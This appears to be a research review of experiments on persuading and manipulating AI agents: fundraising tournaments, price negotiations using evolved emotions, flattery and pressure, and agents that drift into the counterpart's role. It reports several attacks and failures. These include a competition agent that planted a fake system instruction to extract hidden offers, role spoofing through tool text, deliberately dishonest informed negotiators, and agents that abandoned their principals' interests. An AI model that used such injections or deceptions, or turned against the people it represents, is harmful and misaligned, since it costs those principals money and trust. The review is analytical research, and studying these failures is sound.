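| All fifteen | 1,049 | 47% | 2% |
| Without the three that kept nearly everything as holders | 839 | 41% | 3% |
| Without the two fine-tuned to persuade | 779 | 29% | 2% |
| Without either group | 599 | 22% | 4% |

The 29% row is probably the best guide for someone choosing among existing models. The researchers made the fine-tuned agents themselves, and one of them gave away 84% of its money, up from 12% before fine-tuning. The three firm holders are ordinary models that anyone can use, so there is less reason to exclude them.

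In the full set of games, matchups account for another 3% of the variation, and 48% is variation between games that the agents' identities don't explain. Two agents with the same instructions often reached quite different results from one game to the next. Among the predictable factors, the holder matters most.

A variance share also depends on who takes part. If all fifteen requesters write similar appeals, requester identity will explain little of the variance, even if a much better appeal exists. No one searched for the messages that would get the most money from a given holder, so the 2% is not an upper bound on what a requester using such messages could take.

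The requesters' messages mattered somewhat more than their identities suggest. Sadab and colleagues measured seven features of the messages, such as length, urgency and whether they named a dollar amount. These features explain 14% of the variance when entered before the agents' identities and 4% when entered last. Part of this relationship is reverse causation, because games in which the holder gives money last longer and leave room for more requests.

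### Charitable and emotional appeals

Nearly all the money in both tournaments went to good causes. The January prompt let requesters choose between selling and fundraising, but 188 of the 199 games in which they received money involved a donation. Holders donated 27.7% of their money on average, and spent similar amounts on the few purchases and investments. These counts leave out games that raised nothing, so they don't measure how often each kind of pitch failed.

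In October, every requester was a fundraiser. The requesters labeled 35.5% of their own turns as relying on gratitude and rapport, 17.1% on emotional appeal and 0.6% on explicit logical argument. In half the games the requester spoke for one identifiable person in need, and in the other half for a group in a humanitarian crisis. Fundraisers often assume that people give more to a single named victim than to a group, although researchers dispute the effect.

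Requesters named a protagonist in 80% of turns when speaking for one person and in 44% when speaking for a group. They still received similar shares of the money, 19.8% for one person and 22.0% for a group.

Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none, so Sadab and colleagues ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out differences above a chosen size. The data ruled out differences above 0.2 standard deviations, or roughly 6.50 dollars a game, but the test failed at a stricter margin of 0.15. Even the 0.2 margin is wide, since the average loss was about 21 dollars. However, the data rule out any sizeable advantage for the single victim, because the appeal for one person raised at most about 1.10 dollars more than the appeal for a group.

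Both versions were emotional appeals for charity, so the result doesn't show whether such an appeal works better than asking for money without naming a cause. The holders also had to write private reasoning before each reply, which may have weakened the effect of emotion.

In 149 of the October games, the holder gave away more than half its money, which is more than concern for fairness would explain. The Fehr-Schmidt formula predicts that nobody would do this, because each dollar beyond half costs the giver money and leaves it with less than the other agent. But the formula treats a dollar as worth the same to both sides, and a holder may have believed that a family in a story needed the money more. It may also have come to see itself mainly as a donor and given little thought to keeping the money. The transfers alone don't distinguish these explanations.

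Both tournaments forbade deception, but Sakhawat and Sadab found that requesters usually invented their stories, making up names, organisations and tales of distress. The October prompts invited requesters to construct their own narrative while still banning deception. The ban may have prevented other lies, such as a claim that the holder had already promised the money. Neither tournament included requesters who were free to lie, so nobody knows how much more they would have taken.

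### Refusing, asking for proof and the first turn

The two tournaments seem to disagree about whether a holder should say no. In January, asking for proof or credentials went with keeping the money (a correlation of 0.38), and so did delaying (0.18). Explicit refusals were slightly more common in games where the holder lost money. Sakhawat and Sadab suggest that a flat no invites a counterargument, while a request for proof interrupts the pitch. In October, by contrast, the holders that refused most often on the first turn lost the least. The correlations compare different things:

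| | January | October |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as refusing | Words such as "no" or "I will not", anywhere in the game | Giving no money on the first turn |
| What is compared | 280 individual games | 15 holders, averaged over their games |
| Outcome | Money kept | Money lost |
| Correlation | −0.14 | −0.73 |

If a holder's first reply is "Which charity is this, and can I see its registration?", it counts as a refusal under the October measure, because the holder gave nothing, but as a request for proof under the January measure. If a holder gives 20 dollars on the first turn and later says "No, that's all I can do," the January measure records a refusal in a game the holder partly lost, while the October measure records a first-turn concession. Both results can therefore be true, and the January result is weak evidence against refusing, since a holder that has already given something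 has more occasion to say no.

The tournament was a weak test of the advice to ask for proof. The judge scored every conditional offer as zero, so a holder lost nothing by promising 20 dollars on proof of the story. The requesters had made up their causes and had no documents to show, but a real counterpart might have genuine proof or a convincing forgery.

The October correlation is partly built in as well, because a holder's first-turn gifts count toward its total loss. When Sadab and colleagues measured refusals in a random half of each holder's games and losses in the other half, the correlation was still −0.75. This split removes the effect of chance in particular games but not the arithmetic link. Gemini 2.5 Flash was one exception to the pattern. It refused on only 27% of first turns but gave away only 10.8% of its money, because its opening gifts were small.

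Holders gave nothing on the first turn in 651 games. In 492 of these they never gave anything, though 35 of the 492 ended at once because the requester's model failed to respond. In the other 159 they gave in later and lost 41.6% of their money on average, compared with 38.5% for holders that gave on the first turn. Holders that refuse at first are therefore likely to keep refusing, but those that give in later lose about as much as those that give in immediately. A developer who scripted a "no" as the agent's opening reply might gain little.

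The first turn is still useful as a test. Sadab and colleagues found that twenty opening requests per agent ranked the holders by their later losses about as well as forty did, with a correlation of −0.74. When a holder noted a persuasion attempt in its private reasoning, its odds of giving money on that turn were about a third lower than on its other turns.

### The instruction to keep the money

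Holders in both tournaments were told to prioritize keeping their money. Sadab and colleagues acknowledge that their 47% may partly measure how strictly each model follows that instruction, and they didn't run a version with a neutral prompt. Four models played in both tournaments, so comparing their results gives some idea of how much the set-up matters.

| Holder | Share given away, January | Share given away, October |
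|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 18.2% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.5% | 10.8% |

All four models gave away less in October than in February, and two of the models that "never lose" in October had lost appreciable sums in February. The October prompt told the holder to manage the money responsibly and keep as much as possible, which is firmer than February's instruction to be a savvy consumer. October also had different opponents and added private reasoning, so the cause can't be identified from this comparison. The results do suggest that a model's resistance depends partly on the situation its developer puts it in.

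Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, includes a version of the OpenAI game, *Make Me Pay*, with three prompts for the holder: one calling for sensible caution, one with a warning that the other party will try to deceive the holder and a ban on giving money for any reason, and one with the goal of giving the money away as soon as possible. A round robin under all three would separate the effect of the instruction from that of the model.

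There is also no agreed right answer in these games. The prompts allow donations, so a holder that gives 5 dollars to a plausible cause has arguably followed its instructions, yet the donation is scored as a loss. The holder is also spending its own imaginary winnings, whereas an agent in a real transaction would be spending its principal's money.

### Disagreements without money

Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, also found that the listener matters more than the speaker, in a setting where the models had nothing to give away. Seven open models labeled texts as positive or negative, or as literal or sarcastic, and answered yes-or-no questions. When two models disagreed, one of them saw the other's answer and explanation next to its own and decided again. Laustsen and colleagues repeated each step ten times and measured how far the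 listener's choices moved toward the speaker's answer, from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete reversal.

In the peer-influence study, the average movement varied more across listeners (standard deviation 0.19) than across speakers (0.10), a variance ratio of about 3.6. The ratio in the October tournament was 23 with all fifteen agents and 5 without the extreme ones, so the study supports the direction of the tournament result but suggests a smaller difference.

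Confidence did not make listeners harder to persuade. Gemma 27B was the easiest to persuade, even though it labelled nearly every text consistently across ten tries. In 7 to 15% of cases, depending on the task, disagreement made listeners more sure of their original answer.

Most scores were above 0.5, so listeners changed their answers far more readily than the holders gave up money. They also had better reason to, since a peer that labels a text differently may be right, and accuracy on the sarcasm task improved after the exchange. This is influence on beliefs, and a listener loses nothing of value by changing its answer, so the study doesn't test whether conversation can make a model care more about another party.

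To test directly whether the speaker's argument matters, Laustsen and colleagues swapped the explanations, so that each model saw its own reasoning attributed to the other and the other's reasoning attributed to itself. Llama 70B then moved less toward the opposing answer (0.43, down from 0.58), and GPT-OSS 20B moved more (0.39, up from 0.11). Both gave more weight to the explanation GPT-OSS had written, whichever model the prompt attributed it to.

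## Simulated price negotiations with flattery, emotion and pressure

A holder that pays a fundraiser gets nothing back, but a seller that lowers its price may win a sale it would otherwise have lost. The size of a concession therefore doesn't show whether the counterpart's words harmed the seller.

### Private limits and scores

In the usual experiment, a buyer agent and a seller agent negotiate the price of one product. Each has a private limit, its reservation value, which is s for the seller and b for the buyer. They exchange messages and offers until one accepts, one breaks off or the rounds run out. If b is below s, the right outcome is no deal.

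The simplest scores are the deal rate, which is the share of negotiations that end in agreement, and the discount from the asking price. A third score, the surplus share, shows how the two sides divided the gain from a deal at price p. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* defines it as follows:

buyer's share = (b − p) / (b − s)

seller's share = (p − s) / (b − s)

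Free conversation makes these scores hard to compute, because a remark like "I could maybe see 90" may or may not be an offer. In that tournament, the agents place offers through a separate command, so chat never binds them. Other researchers use an extra model to extract the prices from the text, which adds some error.

### What a concession buys

Suppose the buyer of the piano from the opening example is privately willing to pay up to 2,100 dollars. The owner still won't accept less than 1,900 dollars, so a sale can create 200 dollars of surplus.

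| The agent's price moves | Owner's gain at the new price | What the move bought |
|---|---|---|
| From 2,400 to 2,100 | 200 | The sale |
| From 2,100 to 2,000 | 100 | Nothing |
| From 2,000 to 1,900 | 0 | Nothing |
| From 1,900 to 1,600 | −300 | A sale worse than no sale |

The agent can't see that the buyer would pay 2,100, so it has to compare what each price would earn on average. A sale at 2,000 earns the owner half as much as a sale at 2,100, so the lower price is better only if it more than doubles the chance of selling. If half of all buyers would pay 2,100, even a certain sale at 2,000 only matches the average earnings from asking 2,100.

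Giving way quickly may not buy deals at all. In the Yale tournament that supplied the definition of surplus share, five models from 2025 and earlier met in every pairing over the same 600 listings, for 15,000 negotiations. The most successful model opened far above cost and came down in measured steps, and it had both the highest surplus share and the highest deal rate. The buyer that gave way most readily captured the least surplus and also closed the fewest deals. With only five models, though, the habit of conceding may go along with other weaknesses. (Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) relays a university notice from December that appears to describe the same tournament.)

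Even when nobody is trying to manipulate them, agents make concessions that gain them nothing, as the overspending buyers of Zhu and colleagues did. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer's agent with 500 dollars to spend on an iPhone that agreed to pay 900, apparently because that was a discount from 1,000. *Towards Fair and Trustworthy Agent-to-Agent Negotiations in Consumer Settings* (2025) also reports buyers that offered more than the retail price. A study of emotional tactics therefore needs a control group of negotiations without those tactics, or it will attribute to them mistakes the agent would have made anyway.

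### From feigned desperation to evolved emotions

The best-known early result comes from *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024), which introduced NegotiationArena, a platform on which language models divide resources, trade and haggle over prices. An agent that pretended to be desperate raised its payoff by about 20% against GPT-4. The experimenters chose this act, and the agent kept it up throughout.

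Long, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEmo*, had a computer search for the best sequence of acts. They worked only on the buyer. Its emotional policy is a table with seven rows and seven columns, one for each of anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutrality. Each row gives the probabilities of the next emotion, given the present one. The search runs like this:

1. The program creates 20 policies at random.
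2. Each policy steers a buyer through negotiations. Before every turn, the program draws the next emotion from the table and adds a line such as "You feel angry" to the buyer's prompt.
3. The policy earns a reward that rises with the buyer's savings and falls with the number of turns. A failed negotiation earns nothing.
4. The best quarter of the policies survive unchanged. The program recombines and randomly alters the others, and the cycle repeats for five generations.

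Three models (GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1) played buyer and seller in all nine pairings, across 20 listings worth 50 to 5,000 dollars. The sellers had no emotional instructions. Long and colleagues compared the evolved buyers with buyers given no emotional instructions and buyers that kept one emotion throughout. The evolved buyers saved the most in every pairing, closed nearly every deal and needed fewer turns. In a separate test, average savings rose from 11.4% after one generation to 41.7% after five, then levelled off. Since the first-generation buyers also displayed changing emotions, much of the gain seems to come from finding the right order for them.

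Buyers with a fixed negative emotion often got better prices than unemotional buyers, but they closed fewer deals than cheerful ones. Which emotion worked depended on the seller. GPT-5-mini gave way to anger and disgust but held firm against sadness and fear, while DeepSeek did roughly the reverse. Gemini barely reacted to any fixed emotion but still conceded on price to the evolved buyers.

These gains may not fully carry over to other opponents, because Long and colleagues tested each policy on the opponents it had evolved against. This setup fairly represents a counterpart who can practise privately on a commercially available agent, but not one who meets an unfamiliar agent. Long and colleagues also prompted both sides to be flexible and not to fixate on small price differences, which gave the sellers some licence to give way.

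In one printed transcript, a seller asks 120 dollars for a chandelier, and the buyer's private ceiling is 108. The buyer sighs, offers 60 and, when the seller drops to 105, says tearfully that it would have to skip meals to pay even 85. The seller says it is pained to hear this, and they agree on 100. (One of the buyer's turns contains lines that belong to the seller.) The buyer could already have accepted 105, so the seller gained nothing by cutting the last 5 dollars. In a second transcript, the buyer of a used car cites medical bills and the need to get to work. The seller moves from 2,600 to 2,500 dollars, although the buyer's ceiling was 2,700.

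The transcripts don't show whether these invented hardships worked on the sellers' beliefs or on their social preferences.

Sellers also used false urgency and scarcity. Some threatened to raise the price unless the buyer committed within five rounds, some reserved a discount for "immediate decision-makers", and some made false claims about the product's condition or the demand for it. The sellers more likely learned these tactics from sales talk in their training data than from the evolutionary search, because the search changed only the buyers. Long and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the sellers learned them through the search. The experiment measured what evolved buyers saved, so it doesn't estimate how much a seller gains by setting a false deadline.

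### Who walks away from an angry buyer

In *Deal Me Maybe* (August 2026), Luca, Singh and Lepri made each buyer and each seller angry, fearful, sad, surprised, happy or neutral, which gives 36 combinations. Copies of the same model played both roles and negotiated the prices of 350 real products. The experiment covered five models, all from early 2025 or before. Each emotional agent's prompt contained the emotion's label, a line on how to behave and an instruction to display the emotion throughout.

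The buyer's budget was 20% above the retail price in half the trials and 20% below the seller's cost in the other half. In the low-budget trials no valid deal existed, so the buyer should have left. Deal rates therefore look low even for the most agreeable buyers.

| Buyer's emotion | Deal | Buyer rejected | Rounds ran out | Discount when a deal closed | Average discount, counting failures as zero |
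|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 0.4% | 87.2% | 12.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Fearful | 3.5% | 54.9% | 41.6% | 17.4% | 0.6% |
| Neutral | 15.3% | 56.9% | 27.7% | 8.6% | 1.3% |
| Happy | 28.9% | 30.3% | 40.8% | 10.1% | 2.9% |

The last column is the deal rate multiplied by the discount. Happy buyers did best on this measure by a wide margin, although fearful buyers got a better price in the few deals they closed.

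After each seller's message, the buyer accepts, rejects or continues, and the seller has no way to leave. The 87% were therefore all cases in which the angry buyer broke off, not cases in which the seller refused to deal with it. Telling an agent to act angry made it reject offers, including many within its budget. This is a warning to anyone who gives their own agent that instruction, but it shows little about how an agent responds to an angry counterpart.

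The sellers' concessions are more relevant to that question. Luca and colleagues report that sellers cut their price by about 13% of retail per round when they faced angry buyers and by 4.5% when they faced happy ones. The concessions to angry buyers led to almost no deals, but the sellers lost almost no money by making them, since an offer lapses when the buyer rejects it. The percentages are doubtful. At 13% a round, the six rounds of a typical angry negotiation would remove three quarters of the price. Luca and colleagues seem to have divided every average cut by one average price, since the dollar cuts and percentages in their tables have a constant ratio of about 1.5 million dollars. The few dozen houses in the catalogue, one of them listed at 12.5 million dollars, would then dominate the result.

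The effect of a seller's emotions on the buyer is easier to isolate among buyers with no emotional instructions. These buyers agreed to a deal in 16.4% of negotiations with neutral sellers, 7.6% with angry ones, 13.5% with happy ones and 27.2% with surprised ones. But the sellers' emotions also changed their prices. Across all buyers, the discount in closed deals averaged 7.8% with angry sellers, 16% with neutral ones and 17.5% with surprised ones, so the buyers may have been responding only to the price.

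The two studies' results on anger seem to conflict. Anger often earned the buyers in *EvoEmo* a better price, but here it ended nearly every negotiation. One likely explanation is that the *EvoEmo* prompts pushed both agents toward agreement, since an angry agent told to be flexible would complain but keep bargaining instead of leaving. The behaviour line in the prompt doesn't explain the difference, because Luca and colleagues got similar deal rates with the emotion label alone.

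### Warmth, dominance and a false therapist

In both of those experiments, the researchers assigned the emotions. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) instead ran a competition at MIT in which 278 participants from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents took part in 180,098 negotiations, including over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. GPT-4.5 then scored each agent's instructions from 0 to 100 on warmth (friendliness, sympathy and interest in the other side's needs) and separately on dominance (firmness about one's own interests).

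Warm agents did better overall because they reached agreement more often. When Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents had earned fewer points than cold ones, and dominant agents had earned more. As in the piano example, warm agents on average gave up some value per deal for a better chance of agreement, and the gain outweighed the loss.

This time the counterparts could leave. An agent called "The Art of the Deal" had instructions to win by ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to claim any value. In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, the senior researcher Jared Curhan cautions that a party with very poor alternatives may stay at the table however coldly the other side behaves, so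 warmth probably matters less when power is very unequal.

"Therapist 2.0" is the more worrying design. Its author told it to put rapport above everything else ("You aren't a negotiator, you're a therapist") and then to use what it learned by listening to extract as much value as possible. It did well at closing deals, creating joint value, claiming value for itself and satisfying its counterparts. An agent on the receiving end would have had little reason to report a problem, and its principal would have seen a completed deal and a friendly transcript. MIT Sloan doesn't report how much more the therapist took than an equally firm agent that didn't build rapport, so its success can't be credited to rapport alone.

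Another strong performer, "Inject+Voss", used a planted command rather than social pressure. It sent its counterparts a message that looked like a system instruction, asking them to list their offers from opening to final and promising that the agent would not see the answers. It then held out for the terms they had revealed. "Inject+Voss" ranked in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction, whereas the therapist agent's counterparts rated it well.

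The competition's main weakness as evidence is that nobody assigned warmth at random. Participants who asked for empathy may also have written better instructions in general. Vaccaro and colleagues adjusted for dominance, but not for this skill. The negotiations were also one-off, so a counterpart that gave away too much had no chance to be more careful in a second meeting.

### Whether flattery works by itself

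Any discount an agent gives because of a compliment is a concession to the words alone. The closest evidence comes from the competition, where expressions of gratitude, positive language and questions in the transcripts were all associated with reaching a deal and with higher value.

This correlation doesn't establish an effect of flattery. Agents that are about to agree tend to thank each other, so the thanks may follow from the coming agreement rather than help cause it. The warm agents also did all of these things together, along with whatever else their authors had told them to do, so the correlation can't isolate the effect of any one behavior. Thanking someone for an offer is also different from praising them.

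A direct test would be easy to run. An experimenter could replay one moment of a negotiation many times with the same buyer's offer, adding a compliment in some replays and irrelevant text in others, and then compare the seller's next prices. Lorè and colleagues used irrelevant text as a control in simple games. Neither the emotion experiments nor the competition included such a test, so they don't show whether praise affects prices at all.

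### Claims about private facts

Pressure and charm often come with a factual claim, such as "I paid more than that for it myself". *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) measured how much agents believe such claims. The agents bargained over ten cheap goods, including rice, soap and tinned tuna, for up to six rounds. In each round, the buyer and seller named their prices and wrote messages at the same time. If the buyer's bid reached the seller's ask, they traded at the midpoint.

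In some trials both agents knew both limits, and in others each knew only its own. In the rest, one agent knew both limits, while the other knew its own and the range from which the program had drawn its counterpart's. The ranges never overlapped, so a profitable deal always existed. Afterwards GPT-5.2, which saw the true limits, scored the agents' honesty and credulity from 0 to 4. A credulity score of 2 means that an agent weighs claims critically, and 3 means that it tends to trust them without pushing back.

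All five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, were dishonest when they knew more than the other side. Their honesty scores were between 1.0 and 1.3, close to the level for misleading statements that are technically true. The less informed agents leaned toward trust, with credulity scores between 2.25 and 2.7. When neither side knew the other's limit, as in most real haggling, most agents were warier, with credulity scores from 1.4 to 2.1.

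Despite its lies, the informed side got the smaller share of the surplus in every model. Standard theory predicts the opposite, because the informed side knows how far it can push. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 sold to a copy of itself that didn't know the seller's limit, the buyer took 70% of the surplus and the seller 29%. If the seller would accept as little as 1.30 dollars for a kilogram of rice and the buyer would pay up to 2.90, that split gives a price of about 1.78 dollars, compared with 2.10 for an even split.

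Miceli-Barone and colleagues think that the uninformed side opens with an ambitious price, not knowing what is realistic, and that the informed side makes concessions toward it. They also blame the uninformed agents' credulity for the price gaps, but in their tables the uninformed side gains. An agent can sound trusting and still bargain well, so a judge who reads transcripts for gullibility may flag the wrong agent.

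### What training for profit changes

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour. The reward was the agent's own share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. They trained a buyer against an untrained seller, a seller against an untrained buyer, and finally one model in both roles at once.

Training a buyer moved the price in its favour by about 45% of the available surplus. Training a seller moved it by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method. The trained agents also became less honest, with sellers dropping by up to 0.72 points on the four-point scale. In the most extreme case, the average price was above the untrained buyer's limit, so that buyer must have offered or accepted more than it was allowed to pay. This left its principal worse off than if it had bought nothing.

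The trained agents' language barely changed. In the transcript that Miceli-Barone and colleagues print for comparison, the model wrote the same bland pleasantries before and after training, and only its numbers became more aggressive, so a scan for emotional manipulation would have found nothing. Sticking to a price was evidently enough for a small model with its reasoning switched off.

When one model learned both roles, prices shifted toward the seller and more negotiations failed, which destroyed up to 14% of the surplus. The Yale researchers found a related problem with the same family of models, where training on self-play examples roughly doubled the model's share of the surplus but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning against a fixed, stronger opponent then restored the deals but lost part of the gain. The researchers trace this to a reward that didn't distinguish sensibly refusing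 a deal from accepting a bad price, and they propose explicitly penalizing the model for breaking its own limit.

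## Transcript studies of agents that take over the counterpart's role

The agents in those price negotiations bargained for their own side, however badly. But an agent can also stop serving its principal without anyone persuading it to. For example, a customer's agent may start talking as if it worked for the hotel partway through a booking, and sometimes it makes decisions that way too.

Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) named this failure in *Echoing* and measured how often it happens. They paired a customer's agent with a seller's agent to arrange a hotel room, a car or a supply contract. Each agent had private tools and private instructions giving its identity, aims and points system. In the published hotel prompt, the customer's agent has a limit of $150 a night. It gains a point for every dollar below the limit and loses one for every dollar above. Wi-Fi, which the guest requires,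 is worth 5 points, and breakfast and late checkout are worth 3 each.

Shekkizhar and colleagues tested 22 versions of the customer's agent, counting different reasoning settings of one model separately. They paired each version with three sellers, for 66 configurations and more than 2,500 conversations. They also ran a medical consultation between a doctor's agent and a patient's agent, with no money involved.

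### One booking, step by step

In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Flash acted for the guest and GPT-4o for the hotel.

1. The hotel's agent offers late checkout for an extra 20 dollars, which brings Room 103 to 160 dollars a night, and asks whether the customer wants to go ahead.
2. The customer's agent should now accept, refuse or haggle. Instead it replies that it has saved the offer "for you", lists what "you'll be getting", and asks whether it can help with anything else or finalise the booking.
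3. The hotel's agent confirms the room at 160 dollars.

The remark about saving the offer may have been true, since customers' agents had a tool for storing offers. The rest is what a hotel clerk would say. Each agent asked the other whether to proceed, so no one agreed to the price on the guest's behalf. Under the published points system, the room was worth 15 points to the guest without late checkout (10 for the price and 5 for Wi-Fi) and −2 with it.

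The transcript fits two explanations. The agent may have changed sides, in which case it would be choosing whatever made the hotel money. Or it may have copied the hotel's manner of speaking and stopped considering the price.

### How the study counted role loss

GPT-4o judged each completed conversation using a description of the two roles. It flagged a conversation if any message suited the other party better than the agent that sent it, and identified that agent and the first such message.

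People then labelled a balanced sample of conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts, and agreed with the judge 91.1% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.82. Shekkizhar and colleagues give the sample as 150 conversations, but their percentages fit 30 from each kind of deal, or 90 in all. If the sample was 90, people confirmed role loss in 39 of the 45 conversations the judge had flagged and found it in 2 of the 45 it had not flagged. If those error rates held for every model, a reported rate of 5% would mean a true rate of about 9%, and a reported 70% would mean about 62%.

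GPT-4o flagged 28.0% of a second sample, while three other judge models flagged between 38.3% and 46.2%. The other judges probably flagged too much, since correcting GPT-4o's rate with the human labels in the same way gives about 27%. Shekkizhar and colleagues instead take the gap as a sign that their rates may be too low.

Definitions also differ between studies. *SmartSalesBench* (2026), which tests sales agents on simulated customers, scores "role inversion" separately from completed sales. Its definition includes a customer who gives in without a reason in the story, so an ordinary bad concession can count as a change of role.

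### Which agents, and when

The customer agent lost its role in about 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on its model. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 64 to 73% of conversations across every kind of deal, and GPT-5 in 2 to 10%. GPT-4o ranged from 17% in supply contracts to 58% in car sales. Larger models were not necessarily better at keeping their role, as two small or mid-sized Llama 3.1 models averaged 11.5% and 9.1%, below many larger ones.

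Reasoning models had an average failure rate of 32.8%, compared with 37.7% for models that answered without reasoning. Increasing the reasoning effort barely changed the rate, which was 32.7%, 32.8% and 32.9% at the low, medium and high settings. Telling the agent explicitly whose interests it served did not eliminate the failure.

Most models kept their roles in the medical consultations, and Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that a doctor's clear authority protects against drift. Llama 3.1 8B, however, lost its role in 30% of consultations. In one consultation, a patient's agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash interpreted its own blood sugar readings for the doctor.

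The failure typically began late, at turn 7.6 on average. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 rarely failed, but when they did, the failure began earlier, around the third or fourth turn.

### Completed deals and good deals

About 93% of the conversations ended in a completed transaction. The judge examined only those conversations, so a completion score would count every case of role loss in the reported rates as a success.

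A completed deal with role loss isn't necessarily a bad one, though. The published transcripts include these four:

| Deal and customer's model | What the customer's agent did | Effect on the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Confirmed the booking like a clerk | Paid 160 dollars, 10 above the limit in the published prompt |
| Car, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Made an offer as if it were the dealer | Got for 35,000 dollars what the dealer had priced at 36,000 |
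| Hotel, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Repeated the hotel's welcome after booking | None, as the price was already fixed at 140 dollars |
| Hotel, Claude Sonnet 4 | Kept its role throughout | Paid 175 dollars, 25 above the same limit |

In the car sale, the buyer's agent said it could "include" the reversing camera and hold the price at 35,000 dollars, and the dealer's agent agreed. The last row is the example of an agent keeping its role, but that agent overspent the most if its limit was the published one.

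Role loss can be much more serious than any of these. In one supply negotiation, a buyer's agent running on OpenAI's o3 at high reasoning effort wrote a formal proposal to sell 100,000 battery cells for 320,000 dollars. Shekkizhar and colleagues measure how often agents lose their role, but they don't compare the customer's points in conversations with and without role loss, so their study doesn't show how much it affects those points on average.

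### Explanations

Shekkizhar and colleagues favour training as the explanation. Developers train chat models mostly to be a human's helpful assistant, which in a sale is usually the company's role, so a model playing the customer may slip back into the role it knows. As evidence, they report that customers' agents lost their roles more often than sellers' agents in all three kinds of deal. But they chose the three seller models partly because those models rarely echoed, while the 22 customer models included the most susceptible ones. A fair comparison would put the same models in both roles equally often.

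*Sell More, Play Less* (2026) comes closer to testing the training account. It had models write the customer's next line in real sales conversations, and GPT-4o judged whether each line belonged to a salesperson. The rate was 17.4% for GPT-4o's own lines and 8.8% for a model trained to play the customer. Two other models trained to imitate users did worse than GPT-4o, at 21.6% and 18.8%. Training evidently matters, but training to imitate users in general doesn't seem to be enough.

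A model's internal activations also provide some evidence. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on the same dialogues once as the user and once as the assistant, and took the average difference between its activations as a "user" direction. Pushing the model along this direction made its requests shorter and more casual, and raised the share of dialogues it would abandon early from 48% to 67%. The direction pointed modestly away from traits such as accommodation and cooperativeness. In long simulated conversations, the model's activation along this direction faded over successive turns. This would be expected if the assistant's habits gradually return, but the model was simulating users who wanted help, not negotiators, and nobody checked whether the fading predicts a switch in roles.

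Mislabeled messages may also explain role loss. Chat software labels each message in a model's input as coming from either the user or the assistant, and the assistant is the model itself. If two agents share one transcript with fixed labels, one of them sees its own words marked as its partner's. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) tested this explanation by changing only the labels. With a shared transcript, people found role loss in 9 to 82% of conversations, depending on the pair of models. When each agent saw its own messages marked as its own, they found none. An automated judge still flagged 3 to 24% of those conversations, which is a reason for caution about rates based on a judge alone.

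Wrong labels probably don't explain why the hotel's customer took over the hotel's role, however. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' published code, each agent appears to have its own history, with its own messages marked correctly. But even with correct labels, the counterpart's messages are marked as the user's, and the model has learned to help the user. In one reasoning trace, a customer's agent calls the hotel's agent "the user". Li and Shi's explanation for disloyalty, that training rewards helping whoever is speaking, would apply here. The trace is a selected example, though, and a model's stated reasoning may not reveal what caused its behaviour.

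Conversation length may also contribute to role loss. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds, perhaps because the opening instruction has less influence as the conversation grows. Role loss began at turn 7.6 on average, which fits this explanation. But conversations with role loss lasted only 9.6 turns on average, so it usually began near the close, when somebody has to confirm the deal and thank the customer. Models have had plenty of practice at this as company assistants, so closing the deal may itself prompt the role loss. An experimenter could separate the two effects by making some agents haggle for twenty turns before a deal was possible and letting others close in three.

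Salesforce, where the *Echoing* team works, describes a loop in which two accommodating agents keep agreeing with each other. In some transcripts the seller does let the customer's mistake pass, but that doesn't establish that the seller's replies caused or prolonged it. In Luo and Laban's shared transcripts, DeepSeek-V3.2 lost the client's role in 12% of conversations with GPT-4o-mini and in 41% with a copy of itself, which hints that the partner matters. The agent's own model mattered more, as in the fundraising tournaments. Averaged over each model's three partners, GPT-4o-mini lost the role in 67% of conversations and Qwen-Plus in 20%.

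### Counterparts who reassign the role on purpose

The sellers in the *Echoing* conversations had no instruction to confuse the customer's agent. But a counterpart can also reassign an agent's role deliberately, by telling the agent that it is someone else or works for someone else. The piano buyer did this mildly when he thanked the owner's agent for being fair to both sides, and customers have talked at least one shop agent into a new character. A filter for suspicious instructions might catch the deliberate tactic, but it would not flag a hotel that merely offers late checkout.

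A counterpart can also impersonate the agent's principal. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) describes tests in which agents received text through their tools that was written to look like the user's, much as an email might contain a forged request to send money. Several models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4, accepted the text as the user's over 95% of the time. In principle, a model could avoid this by checking the label at the start of the message, but that check would fail in a negotiation where the counterpart's messages carry the user's label.

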